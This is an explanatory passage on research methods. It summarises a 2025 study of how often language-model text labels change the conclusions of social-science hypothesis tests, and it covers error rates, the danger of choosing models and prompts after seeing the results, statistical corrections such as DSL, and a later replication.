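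Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often misclassification changes a conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science studies and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. They tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in the other", once with the human labels and once with each set of machine labels. The table shows how often the conclusions differed.

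| Source of the labels | Effect found where people's labels show none | Real effect missed | Real effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rates on hypotheses with and without an effect. Random labels produced far fewer false effects than GPT-4o did. Purely random errors hide effects, so GPT-4o's 26% rate of false effects suggests that its mistakes were related to the groups being compared, as the word "mine" is related to an industry.

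The figures probably overstate how often a substantive conclusion would change, because a result counts as an error even if changing the labels moves it only slightly across the usual significance threshold. Near that threshold, the error rate was close to 70%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to models on sale at the end of 2026. But high accuracy did not remove the risk, since labels with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time on one task.

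Choosing among models and prompts after seeing the results is far more dangerous. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect, and for 68% of the real effects, at least one reversed the sign. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and publishing the results of every combination tried.

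In the same study, DSL and a similar correction both brought false effects down to the expected rate but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false effects to about 10%, but a test on 100 texts rarely finds any effect, real or false. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of error was about 20%.

Newer replications have produced similar findings. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) re-estimated published findings with labels from several models. In one study, machine labels reversed the sign of an effect, while a fine-tuned encoder reproduced the result obtained with human labels. In another, the best language model matched the human labels, and the encoder, RoBERTa, overstated the effect. A researcher could not have predicted which kind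 of model would do better. DSL corrected the estimates in every case, but the intervals were wider when the gold sample was small.
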